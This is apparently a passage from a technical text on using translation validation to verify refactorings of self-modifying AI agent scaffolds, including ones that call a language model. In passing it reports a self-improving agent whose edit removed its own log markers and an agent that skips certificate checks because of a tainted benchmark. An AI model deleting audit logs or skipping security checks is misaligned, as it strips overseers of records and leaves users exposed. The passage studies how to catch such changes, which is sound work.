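The result of translation validation depends on what counts as behavior. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) includes outputs, errors, timing and any state visible from outside. If the owner had listed the log's contents as visible behavior, a validator would have rejected the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's log markers.

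Whether validation finds a fault also depends on what the validator assumes about the outside world. The optimized permission checks described earlier matched the original programs as long as permission never ended without a new access token. A validator that allowed for permission ending at any time would have found the fault before the service introduced delegation.

A correct refactoring preserves a program's faults along with the rest of its behavior. If an agent skips certificate checks because of a tainted benchmark, it will still skip them after any number of validated refactorings. The old version is therefore a good specification only if somebody has reason to trust it.

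### Scaffolds that call a model

A scaffold that calls a language model has no single output to compare, since the same prompt can produce different replies. A validator can instead treat the model as an unknown function, as Necula's validator treats the functions a program calls. It would check that the old and new scaffolds send the model exactly the same text, with the same settings and in the same order, and that they handle every possible reply in the same way. The two agents then have the same chance of every outcome, although individual runs may differ.

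Translation validation works for a reorganized tool or a faster file search. It fails if an edit changes even one word of a prompt, so such an edit still needs trials on tasks. *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) offers a partial alternative that does not compare versions. Each call to the model has a formal contract that the reply must satisfy, and only the properties written into that contract are guaranteed. If a reply breaks the contract, the scaffold calls the model again, and eventually falls back on verified code.

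*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes the tasks that users give an agent from the tasks in which the agent modifies itself. In self-modification tasks, the agent's own code is part of the model's input. Even a refactoring that changes nothing for users therefore changes that input in the next round of self-modification, and may lead to different edits.
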